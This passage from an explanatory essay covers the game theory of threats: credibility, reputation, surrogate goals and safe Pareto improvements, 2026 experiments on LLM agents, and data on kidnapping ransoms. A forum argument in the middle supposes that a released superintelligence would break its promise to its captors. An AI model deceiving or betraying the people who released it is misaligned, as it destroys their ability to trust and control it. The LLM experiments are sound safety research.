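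Ellsberg's lecture opens with a robbery in New York in December 1958. An elderly woman handed a bank teller a note saying she would throw a glass of acid at him unless he gave her money. He gave her $3,420. When police arrested her at a second robbery, her glass held tap water. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, notes that a quick-thinking teller might have refused, because throwing acid would have got her only a longer prison sentence.

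The teller's decision still makes sense, because the money wasn't his. If acid in the face would have been 100 times as bad for him as handing over the money, he should have handed it over unless he was more than 99% sure that she was bluffing. Harford says this is why banks brought in locks and alarms that their staff couldn't override. A robber has less reason to frighten a teller who can't open the safe.

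Real people can't calculate the critical risk very exactly because, as Casselman points out, nobody can measure all the payoffs precisely. The threatener has a similar problem. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) studies a model of deterrence in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It finds that very small changes in how the challenger values the existing situation can change whether she makes a threat.

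### Why it can pay to seem irrational

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, or put up something she will forfeit if she backs down, as Blair does with her deposit. She can also leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener, or seem irrational. Ellsberg thinks Hitler really was irrational.

If Victor thinks there is a 30% chance that Blair will do the harm, she only has to raise his estimate above 40%, not convince him that she is mad. Harford similarly argues that an old woman who robs a bank has already shown that she is unusual, so the teller can't be sure that she will act in her own interest.

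Suppose Blair flies into a rage when she makes her demand. If every committed Blair does this and no responsive one can, the rage proves that she is dangerous. If everyone can do it, Victor learns nothing and his estimate stays at 30%. If a share *s* of responsive Blairs can fake it, his estimate rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*s*), which is above 40% as long as *s* is below about 64%. The rage can therefore work even if more than half of the people who display it don't intend to hurt anyone.

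A forum commenter said people don't use this tactic more often because the other side can often walk away from someone who seems irrational, and because the results are bad when both sides try it.

### The chain-store paradox

If Blair meets many targets, frightening the later ones gives her another reason to do the harm. Economists had trouble explaining this seemingly obvious reason. Reinhard Selten described the difficulty in 1978 with a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, the chain gets 5 and he gets 1. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which leaves them both with 0.

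In the 20th and last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The last competitor knows this and enters. Since a price war in the 19th town couldn't keep him out, the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the 19th competitor enters too. The same argument applies all the way back to the first town. Every competitor enters, and the chain gets 2 in each town, or 40 in total.

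But if competitors believe that the chain will fight in the first 17 towns, they stay out, and the chain gets 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if it has to fight price wars in ten of those towns, it still gets 41. Selten accepted that, under game theory, the chain should share the market everywhere, but he thought that fighting was reasonable by the standards people use, since they also rely on habit and on imagining how events might turn out.

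Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained why the chain fights while keeping the backward reasoning, by dropping the assumption that competitors know exactly what the chain wants. If competitors see even a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain can gain by acting as if it does. It fights because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later competitor would then enter.

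Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar conclusion in the same journal issue. They were responding to economists who thought it irrational to drive out rivals with low prices, because price wars are expensive and raising prices afterwards would attract new rivals. In their model, a firm can lose money in a price war against one rival and still benefit overall, because the war deters others.

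### A street with a hundred shops

Blair's demand has the same structure as Kreps and Wilson's game, with paying in place of staying out. Suppose she makes her demand to 100 shopkeepers, one after another. Each sees what happened to the earlier ones, and at the start they all think there is a 10% chance she is committed to harming everyone who refuses. A lone shopkeeper with this belief should refuse, because 10% is well below the critical risk of 40%. But in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the first 98 shopkeepers pay.

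| Shopkeeper | Chance that a responsive Blair harms him if he refuses | Overall chance of harm if he refuses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 97th | 100% | 100% | Pays |
| 98th | 58% | 62.5% | Pays |
| 99th | 17% | 25% | Refuses |
| 100th, if Blair harmed the 99th | 0% | 40% | Pays one time in four |
| 100th, if Blair backed down | 0% | 0% | Refuses |

We can check this by working backward from the last shopkeeper. A responsive Blair never harms him, because nobody is left to impress. If the 99th shopkeeper refuses, a responsive Blair harms him one time in six. With a 10% chance that she is committed, the overall chance of harm is 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 25%, so he is right to refuse. If she does harm him, the last shopkeeper's estimate that she is committed rises to 0.1/0.25 = 40%. Paying and refusing are then equally good for the last shopkeeper, and he pays a quarter of the time. This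 earns Blair 1 on average, which equals what the harm cost her, so she has no reason to harm the 99th more or less often.

Blair has more to gain from her reputation when she faces the 98th target, so a responsive Blair would harm him 58% of the time if he refused. Refusing is therefore too dangerous for him. She would harm any earlier target who refused, because backing down would lose her all the later payments.

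Even if the shopkeepers initially think there is only a 1% chance that she is committed, the first 95 pay. She would take the money and leave whether or not she is committed, so after 95 payments the shopkeepers still put the chance at 1%.

### How many refusals can she outlast?

The example depends on everyone knowing which shopkeeper is last. A more general argument doesn't need this assumption, and it works even if Blair might also be one of many other types.

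Suppose Blair harms everyone who refuses, whatever her type. A shopkeeper who cares only about his own encounter refuses only if he thinks the chance of harm is at most 40%. When she harms him, the people watching see her do something they also gave at most a 40% chance, but which a committed Blair was certain to do. Their probability that she is committed therefore rises to at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 times what it was. That probability can't go above 1, so only a few such shopkeepers will refuse.

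If *μ* is the initial probability that she is committed and *c* is the critical risk, the number of shopkeepers who refuse is at most

*k* = ln *μ* / ln *c*.

With *μ* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.4, this is just over 5, so at most five shopkeepers ever refuse her, however long the street is. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general version of this bound in 1989.

The bound also limits how badly Blair can do. Suppose she values each encounter at *δ* times the one before it, where *δ* is slightly less than 1. In the worst case, all *k* refusals come at the beginning and cost her 1 each, and she collects 4 every time after that. Her average payoff is therefore at least

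4*δ*ᵏ − (1 − *δ*ᵏ).

If *δ* is 0.99 and *k* is 5, this is about 3.75, nearly the 4 she would get if everyone were certain she was committed. The more patient she is, the less the early refusals matter.

### When the target has a reputation too

These results assume that each shopkeeper deals with Blair only once. If she comes back to Victor every week, he may also want to seem committed. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single competitor can enter repeatedly, and neither side is certain what the other wants. The two may then fight a long price war, each hoping the other will give up first, even if both are virtually certain at the outset to lose money in the short run.

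A similar contest can decide how two people split $10. Suppose each demands $6 and might be an obstinate type who will never take less. Delay reduces the value of any deal by 10% a month. A player who isn't obstinate can give in and take $4 now, or wait, hoping for $6. Waiting costs 40 cents a month and gains $2 if the other player gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other gives in at a rate of at least 20% a month. The longer neither gives in, the more likely it is that both are obstinate.

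Suppose Ann starts with a 4% chance of being obstinate and Ben with a 1% chance. If they both gave in at 20% a month, Ann would convince Ben that she was obstinate before he convinced her, and he would then have no reason to keep waiting. So Ben gives in immediately three times out of four. If he doesn't, the chance that he is obstinate rises to 0.01/0.25 = 4%, the same as Ann's. Both are unlikely to be obstinate, but Ann usually gets her $6 at once because she is slightly more likely to be.

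Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000 that when players in this kind of bargaining can make new offers quickly, the rules about who makes an offer and when hardly matter. The bargaining then becomes a waiting contest like the one between Ann and Ben.

### Who is watching?

A threatener can build a reputation only if others learn what it did. In one forum discussion, a participant distinguished extortion from brinkmanship by asking whether the demand would be worth making even if you knew the target would refuse and you would have to carry out the threat. The participant called the demand extortion if it would still be worth making because others would take the outcome as a warning.

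This nearly reverses the labels of the unresponsive-target test, under which such a demand is an offer, as it was in the protection racket. Harming Victor costs Blair 1, so she gains on average if it makes one onlooker more than 25 percentage points likelier to pay her 4. With ten onlookers, she gains on average if each becomes more than 2.5 points likelier to pay.

The participant applied the distinction to a large retailer that spends $1 investigating each supplier. No supplier will sell for less than $10, and one offers $10.50. The retailer refuses and tells everyone, although replacing that supplier will cost it at least $11. It loses at least 50 cents by refusing, but gains a reputation for insisting on low prices. That reputation helps if suppliers have no other large customer, but a reputation for walking away from good deals would hurt the retailer if suppliers can sell to another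 large customer instead. Racketeers don't have this problem, because shopkeepers can't easily avoid them.

Another participant objected that refusing the supplier costs the retailer nothing if it can find an adequate replacement. Whether this is true depends on the numbers, but the objection shows how hard it can be for a supplier to tell a refusal meant for an audience from an ordinary decision to buy elsewhere.

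The audience can also be the target himself. A blackmailer who holds several compromising photographs can publish one to show that his threat to publish the rest is serious. Refusing in private doesn't help in this case, since the blackmailer isn't trying to impress anyone else.

### The chance of harm depends on what targets do

The value of *q* depends on who chooses to make threats, which depends on how often targets pay. The rule for a single encounter treats *q* as fixed, regardless of what targets do.

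Suppose a city has 100 people who might each threaten a different shopkeeper. Fifty are bluffers, who would give up if refused. Another 45 are planners, who use a hired thug they can't call back once he has set out. The last five are fanatics, who will threaten people and punish refusals no matter how their targets behave. Making a demand takes a little effort, and shopkeepers can't tell the groups apart.

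If shopkeepers pay, all 100 people make threats. Half of them would do the harm, so *q* is 0.5. A shopkeeper who refuses loses 5 on average and one who pays loses 4, so each is right to pay, and together they lose 400.

If everyone knows that shopkeepers refuse, the bluffers and planners have nothing to gain, so only the fanatics make threats and the shopkeepers lose 50 in all. But *q* is now 1, because everyone who would have backed down has been deterred, and a shopkeeper who receives a demand could save 6 by paying. Under the rule for a single encounter, he should therefore pay in both cities, although the city that refuses loses only an eighth as much as the city that pays.

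The best policy for the city depends on a different probability, the share *u* of all would-be threateners who would carry on even if nobody paid. Refusing costs 1,000*u* in total and paying costs 400, so refusing is better if *u* is below 0.4. This is the same limit as before, but *u* is 5% here, while *q* is 50% or 100% depending on what the shopkeepers do.

In the unresponsive-target test, a bluffer or a planner would leave an unresponsive Victor alone, so each is making a threat. A fanatic would harm him anyway, so the baseline is −10 and the demand is an offer. If Victor can't tell who he is dealing with, he can average the baselines. Across everyone who might have threatened him, the average is −0.5, so paying 4 leaves him worse off than the baseline. But if he averages only over people who make demands, he gets −10 in the city that refuses, and every demand there looks like an offer.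 He has to include the people who made no demand, because they are the ones his policy deters.

Knowing this doesn't make it easy to change a city where everyone pays. A planner profits as long as more than a fifth of shopkeepers pay, so planners keep making threats until about 80% refuse. Until then, each shopkeeper who refuses loses 1 more on average than one who pays, and most of the benefit of refusing goes to other people. The shopkeepers also can't simply agree to pay only fanatics, because planners would then have a reason to pose as fanatics.

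The share of real threats can also fall because threateners change their methods. If some targets refuse and nobody can tell planners from bluffers, a planner who could switch to bluffing would gain by no longer having to punish those who refuse. If enough planners switched, *q* would fall below 0.4 and shopkeepers would start refusing for their own sake. Reputation discourages this switch, because everyone would find out if a threatener whom people recognise backed down.

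### When one side cannot read the other

Victor's policy can deter Blair only if her decision depends on it. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows that such dependence can matter even when it comes from a prediction only slightly better than chance. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. People who leave the $1,000 do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But if it fills the box without regard to what you will do, you should take both.

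A forum post used this to argue against hoping for a bargain with an artificial superintelligence. Suppose people have such a system locked up and release it in return for a promise of half the universe. The post argues that the system has a reason to keep its promise only if they would have kept it locked up if it were going to break the promise. If they study its code, don't fully understand it and release it on a guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, they would also have released a treacherous system that looked the same, so the system loses nothing by betraying them. Being able to tell trustworthy systems from treacherous ones slightly better than chance doesn't help much either, because they need to be able to tell whether this particular system will keep its promise.

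A similar problem can prevent an ordinary sale. Suppose Victor has to pay 4 before he receives an item worth 6 to him, and a share *h* of sellers deliver it. He gains on average if *h* is above 2/3. But if he can't tell which sellers will deliver, he buys from all of them, and each gets 4 by keeping the item but only 2 by handing it over. Sellers then have a reason to cheat, so *h* falls, and he stops buying once it is below 2/3. An honest seller would like Victor to see that she is honest, but dishonest sellers have a reason to imitate her.

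The post also argues that a superintelligence would ignore people who threaten to do something to copies of it later. If they make the threat because it might work, their decision depends on whether such systems give in, and refusing is meant to influence that decision. If the system gave in to people who seemed too irrational to respond to incentives, others could exploit this by damaging their own judgement and hiding the evidence that they had done so.

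The author admits that this depends on whom the system expects to meet. If giving in wouldn't encourage anyone else, the system should give in to someone foolish enough to carry out a useless threat. The author thinks such cases are rare but calls this a strong guess. In the city example, the guess is that there are few fanatics and many people who would imitate them.

Being unable to predict the other side can also be an advantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when one player predicts much better than the other, the worse predictor gains, because the better predictor can verify the worse one's commitments. Suppose Victor can see that Blair has committed to punishing a refusal, but she can't see whether he would refuse. Then he can't influence her by committing to refuse, although her commitment can influence him.

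## Can a target redirect threats towards something harmless?

Threateners will sometimes carry out a threat even though the target refuses to give in. A target can try to change what such threateners do when a threat fails, instead of trying to avoid encountering them.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) proposes that the target adopt a "surrogate goal", an added goal whose failure does no harm by the target's original standards. In his example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice makes herself care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. If Bob believes this, he can threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's history, *Surrogate goals and safe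 Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar.

People can't easily rewrite what they care about, so Baumann thinks the idea suits advanced AI systems better. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, retold here with Blair and Victor. Victor (the "principal") lets a software agent make some of his business decisions. Blair tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Victor unless he leaves the local market. Victor can instruct the agent in advance to treat Blair burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Blair can then threaten to burn the money instead.

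The instruction changes which threats the agent responds to, but not how readily it gives in. If it used to give in to 30% of threats to run advertisements, it should now give in to 30% of threats to burn money. Blair is no worse off if she switches, because she has the same chance of success and still loses $100 if she fails. Victor gains because a failed threat no longer hurts him.

### Who gains, and how much?

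Suppose Blair commits to punishing refusals in the original demand, and Victor's agent refuses 10% of the time. Blair gets 3.5 on average and Victor gets −4.6. If she instead burns money worth 1 to her after each refusal, she still gets 3.5, but he gets −3.6. Victor gains only when his agent refuses, since he still pays as often as before. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't prevent the loss from paying.

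Victor would do better with a policy of never giving in if it kept Blair away, since he would then get 0. But Blair would lose 3.5, which gives her a reason to fight the policy. Baumann worries that threateners might punish people for adopting such policies, and that the punishment would fall on what the target originally cares about, since only that would deter a target who hasn't changed yet. A surrogate goal that doesn't change Blair's prospects gives her no reason to fight it. Victor also doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to stay away.

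Victor could adopt a surrogate goal and also refuse to give in to threats. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later refusing falls on the surrogate. If Victor then refused a Blair who ignores refusals, he would get 0 instead of −10. However, if Blair foresees that Victor will start refusing, she has a reason to oppose his adopting the surrogate goal.

Baumann also considers choosing a surrogate whose failure would be good. Victor's agent might treat a donation to his favourite charity as a disaster, so that Blair would carry out a failed threat by donating to that charity. Baumann calls this version especially brittle, and the agent would have to avoid discouraging donations when no one is threatening it.

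### Is it still a threat?

Blair now says, "Pay me 4 or I will burn my own money." If she believed that the agent would never pay, she would keep her money, so the baseline in the unresponsive-target test is 0. By the agent's adopted standards, paying is worth −4 and refusing −10. Both are worse than the baseline, so her demand is a threat.

By Victor's own standards, paying is worth −4 and refusing is worth 0, because the surrogate goal makes the threatened act harmless to him. Paying is worse than the baseline and refusing equals it, so the demand is neither a threat nor an offer. The agent's standards are the better guide to policy here because the agent makes the decision. Victor still loses 4 whenever the agent pays, and he would keep that money if the agent's reputation led Blair to expect a refusal.

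Victor's own standards matter if he can overrule the agent. Once Blair has threatened to burn her money, he can see that refusing to pay wouldn't harm him. If she expects him to overrule the agent, she will threaten his shop instead. He therefore has to commit to letting the agent pay Blair not to burn her money, even though he doesn't care whether she burns it.

### Improving a game without predicting it

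Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. Normally, both representatives bring armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries could instead agree to send their representatives without armies, but tell them to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war.

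| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives pursue the same payoffs in both versions, so they should make the same choices. If they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

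Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach in game *G*, and let *u*ᵢ be country *i*'s real payoff. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every *i*, with certainty.

The countries can accept a safe Pareto improvement without knowing how likely war is, or even agreeing on what would happen without a deal. Such disagreement can block other deals. Tossing a coin for the desert would give each country 1 on average, but a country that thinks its rival will yield expects to get 2 without the coin toss, so it will refuse. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes this obstacle in the game of chicken and adds that players may exaggerate their confidence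 to get a better deal.

The result requires two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is easier to doubt. Schelling showed that people often use names and context to coordinate, and a representative might find it easier to be stubborn when no soldiers are present. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters.

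Each country must also make its instruction depend on the other's, because if only Aliceland sends an army, Aliceland gets 5 and Bobbesia gets −5. So each tells its representative to go unarmed only if the other side has given the same instruction, and otherwise to bring an army and demand the desert. Neither country can then gain by cheating.

Victor's surrogate goal is a one-sided version, since only he has to change his instructions. It qualifies if the agent gives in as often as before and Blair loses no more by burning the money than by carrying out the harm. If the agent pays, both sides get the same as before. If it refuses, Victor gets 0 instead of −10 and Blair is no worse off.

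There are other ways to achieve this besides changing what representatives want. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, a 2024 paper, describes "renegotiation", in which each side's program works out what the two would have done and, if the result is wasteful, replaces it with something better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that agreements that let players pay each other make safe Pareto improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

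### Why might Blair threaten the shop anyway?

Blair chooses her threat based on what she believes about the agent. If she thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, she will threaten the shop, and the agent will respond as it always did. The surrogate goal then neither helps nor hurts Victor.

Convincing her may be difficult. An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because nobody will threaten to burn money without knowing that the agent minds. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start. Oesterheld said on the podcast AXRP that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems than for people, because we can give an AI any goals and change its source code.

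If Blair can't inspect the agent's code, she has to judge its goals by its behaviour. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this creates a conflict. Victor doesn't want his agent to waste money stopping strangers from burning their own money. But if it spends money on protecting his shop and nothing on preventing strangers from burning their money, Blair will conclude that it cares only about the shop.

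Even if the threatener believes the agent has the surrogate goal, she may have no reason to threaten it rather than the original goal when both threats take the same resources and work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But if a threatener overlooks the surrogate and threatens the original goal, the agent will no longer respond as Victor wanted.

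Victor could instead choose a surrogate that Blair would lose slightly less by attacking, but he may not know how much less is enough. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies threateners who privately know how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, including damage to their reputations. Suppose Blair would lose 1 by burning the money and some amount between 0.5 and 1.5 by harming Victor, with every amount equally likely. Half the time, she would lose less by harming Victor, so she threatens that. To draw every threat to the surrogate, Victor would have to pick one that she would lose no more than 0.5 by attacking. But the less she would lose by carrying out a threat, the easier it is for her to profit from making it. If she would lose 0.5, a committed threat is profitable as long as the agent refuses less than 89% of the time, compared with 80% if she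 would lose 1.

Blair might also threaten both goals at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal whose outcomes can get worse without limit. If Alice dreads larger spheres more than smaller ones, Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger sphere, without adding a death threat. The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a threat to kill her would threaten both goals.

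A surrogate goal that works for one target may fail when the threat can also frighten other people. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives, who also want her to live, each adopt a different surrogate goal. Bob may then prefer to threaten her life because that frightens the whole family. Blair's protection racket has the same problem. Burning her own money won't frighten Victor's neighbour unless the neighbour has adopted the same surrogate goal as Victor, so Blair still has a reason to burn the shop.

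To keep the agent from pursuing the surrogate goal when there is no threat, Baumann suggests basing the goal on something so rare that it never comes up by accident, or making the goal active only in response to a threat. The second method requires the agent to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, which he says is quite difficult. The unresponsive-target test is meant to draw this distinction.

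Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal wouldn't want to keep it. Once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate to protect herself from threats to make them, or to stop caring about spheres. Baumann thinks she could commit to making no further changes to her goals. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance could avoid the problem by acting as if it cared about spheres when someone threatened to make one.

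### Trying it on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus, all of which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The experiments tested only the target's side, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal is real or choose to threaten it.

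The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threat was something like spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

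In preliminary runs, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because a model that refuses everything already treats both kinds of threat alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in training text, because someone who makes an odd threat usually has reason to think it will work. They therefore told the models to give in to sufficiently harmful and credible threats and to ignore harmless ones. The models' willingness to give in during the main experiment thus depends partly on these instructions.

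The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats the way a model had answered the matching ordinary threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

The third method used a "scaffold", a program that queried the model in three steps:

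1. Ask whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. If it does, ask for a version with the matching ordinary threat.
3. Ask for a decision about the rewritten text, or about the original if the first step found no such threat.

Each step was a separate conversation, so the model made its decision without seeing the surrogate threat. If it had seen that threat, it might have been less willing to give in, knowing that burning the money wouldn't hurt the user. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

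The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. If *p* is the probability that it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change, and *p*′ is the probability that it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards, the error is the average of (*p*′ − *p*)² across scenarios. Small samples make the error look too large. If both probabilities are 0.5, chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.025, as if the model's behaviour had changed by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this effect, so some of their error estimates are slightly negative.

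Fine-tuning gave the smallest error, the three-step method's error was slightly larger, and the simple prompt's was much larger. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a change of about 3 percentage points. The comparison between the two best methods is imperfect because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so much of the rewriting that the three-step method produced valid answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

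Both methods also left the models' responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and generally didn't make the models more likely to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did poorly on ordinary threats and had inconsistent effects on pointless ones.

To see whether the models would pursue the surrogate goal when nobody was making a threat, the researchers wrote 1,216 situations in which someone could prevent money from burning. For example, an agent might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

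| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning written out first | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The three-step method did best here because a model that finds no surrogate threat in the first step answers the original question as usual. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer this method overall. This method and fine-tuning each had at most a very small effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

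The models could only give in or refuse, which made it easy to match responses to the two kinds of threat. A real business could also answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones of its own. It isn't clear what the agent should do instead when Blair threatens to burn her money, although Blair's chance of success may depend on what the agent does. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

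## What do data and experiments show about refusing threats?

If threateners respond to incentives, people known for refusing should receive fewer threats than people known for paying. Terrorist kidnapping is a good test of this, because governments have followed different policies for decades. The United States and the United Kingdom publicly refuse to make concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. Several other European governments reportedly pay ransoms, though they deny it.

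Researchers who have compared countries disagree about whether refusing concessions reduces kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that winning concessions encouraged terrorists to carry out 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, finds little evidence that the American policy has reduced kidnappings. He has studied hostage cases since the 1970s, mostly at the research organisation RAND.

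### Do countries that pay have more kidnappings?

Brandt and colleagues treat kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate that can jump at dates estimated from the data. They estimate how much the rate rises when kidnappers win concessions. According to Jenkins, they compared the US and UK with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that reportedly pay. The table shows how often kidnappers won a concession.

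| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans slightly more often than for citizens of the ten countries with a reputation for paying. Jenkins thinks this may reflect concessions by other governments and secret ones by the US. Regardless of what the US announced, kidnappers in those years had little reason to think Americans were worth less. American hostages became about half as likely to bring a concession only after 2001.

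The estimated effects are large. Concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten payers after 2008. Over the longer period from 1978 to 2013, Brandt and colleagues put the increase at 26% to 57%. Eight of the ten payers are also in the European Union, so the similar results for the two groups are weaker evidence than they seem. A war can also increase both kidnappings and ransoms, which makes it hard to tell how much the ransoms contributed. Jenkins notes that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to capture than Americans or Britons.

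New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study of 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens become hostages. The US had the most, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and the UK with 137.

These totals don't show that refusing fails. Suppose 100,000 Americans and 40,000 French people work in a region where each would normally face a 3 in 1,000 risk of capture, and the American policy halves that risk for Americans. Kidnappers would then take 150 Americans and 120 French people. The US would have more hostages than France even though its policy had prevented 150 kidnappings. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many people from each country were within the kidnappers' reach, and those figures are hard to find.

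Comparing a country with its own past doesn't help much either. A database that Jenkins uses lists 118 kidnappings of Americans in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The drop after the 1990s fits the theory, since the US made fewer concessions after 2001. But the rate then rose from 4.8 a year to 6.6 with the policy still in place. The circumstances also changed, since many kidnappings in the 1990s were for cash in Latin America, while most in the 2000s took place in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

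### Why might refusal fail to deter kidnappers?

A ransom policy can't affect whom kidnappers choose if they don't know whom they are taking. Jenkins discusses a 2015 study for West Point in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton concluded that jihadist groups often seize whoever they happen to find. Nationality seems to matter more to what happens after the capture. Criminal gangs also capture people and sell them to terrorist groups, and a gang has little reason to care about a government's policy unless buyers pay less for that government's citizens.

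Kidnappers may also doubt that the refusal is real. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. In 2014, a Syrian jihadist group released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but many people suspected a deal. Secret payments also distort the evidence. If kidnappers hear about a payment and researchers don't, it looks to the researchers as if the country refused to pay and still failed to deter kidnappers.

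The American policy also applies only to the government. Families and employers may pay, and the US doesn't prosecute them. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans in the database, and Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were criminal gangs after cash. Such gangs want to be paid and don't care whether the money comes from Washington or the victim's employer.

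Other kidnappers can get what they want even if their demands are refused. They may seek publicity, use hostages as shields against bombing, or make impossible demands so that they can blame a government for the deaths. If a group would have taken hostages anyway for one of these reasons, its ransom demand is an offer under the unresponsive-target test.

South America around 1970 had several of these problems at once. Brazil gave in to the kidnappers of four foreign diplomats within about fifteen months. The number of prisoners it released rose from 15 for the American ambassador to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss, much as the theory predicts. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, kept kidnapping people there, often for publicity and without making any demand.

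In Argentina, the government refused to pay ransoms, but companies paid. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. This is good evidence that threateners respond to incentives, and that one target's refusal can lead them to threaten another. The government's refusal may have protected officials without reducing the total number of kidnappings.

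By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes this mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He makes a similar point about ordinary crime in the US, where families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, but kidnappers are likely to be arrested and severely punished. In the running example, Blair would leave even a reliable payer alone if she expected to lose more from punishment than the 4 she could collect. Kidnappers can therefore respond to incentives even where ransom policy seems to make no difference.

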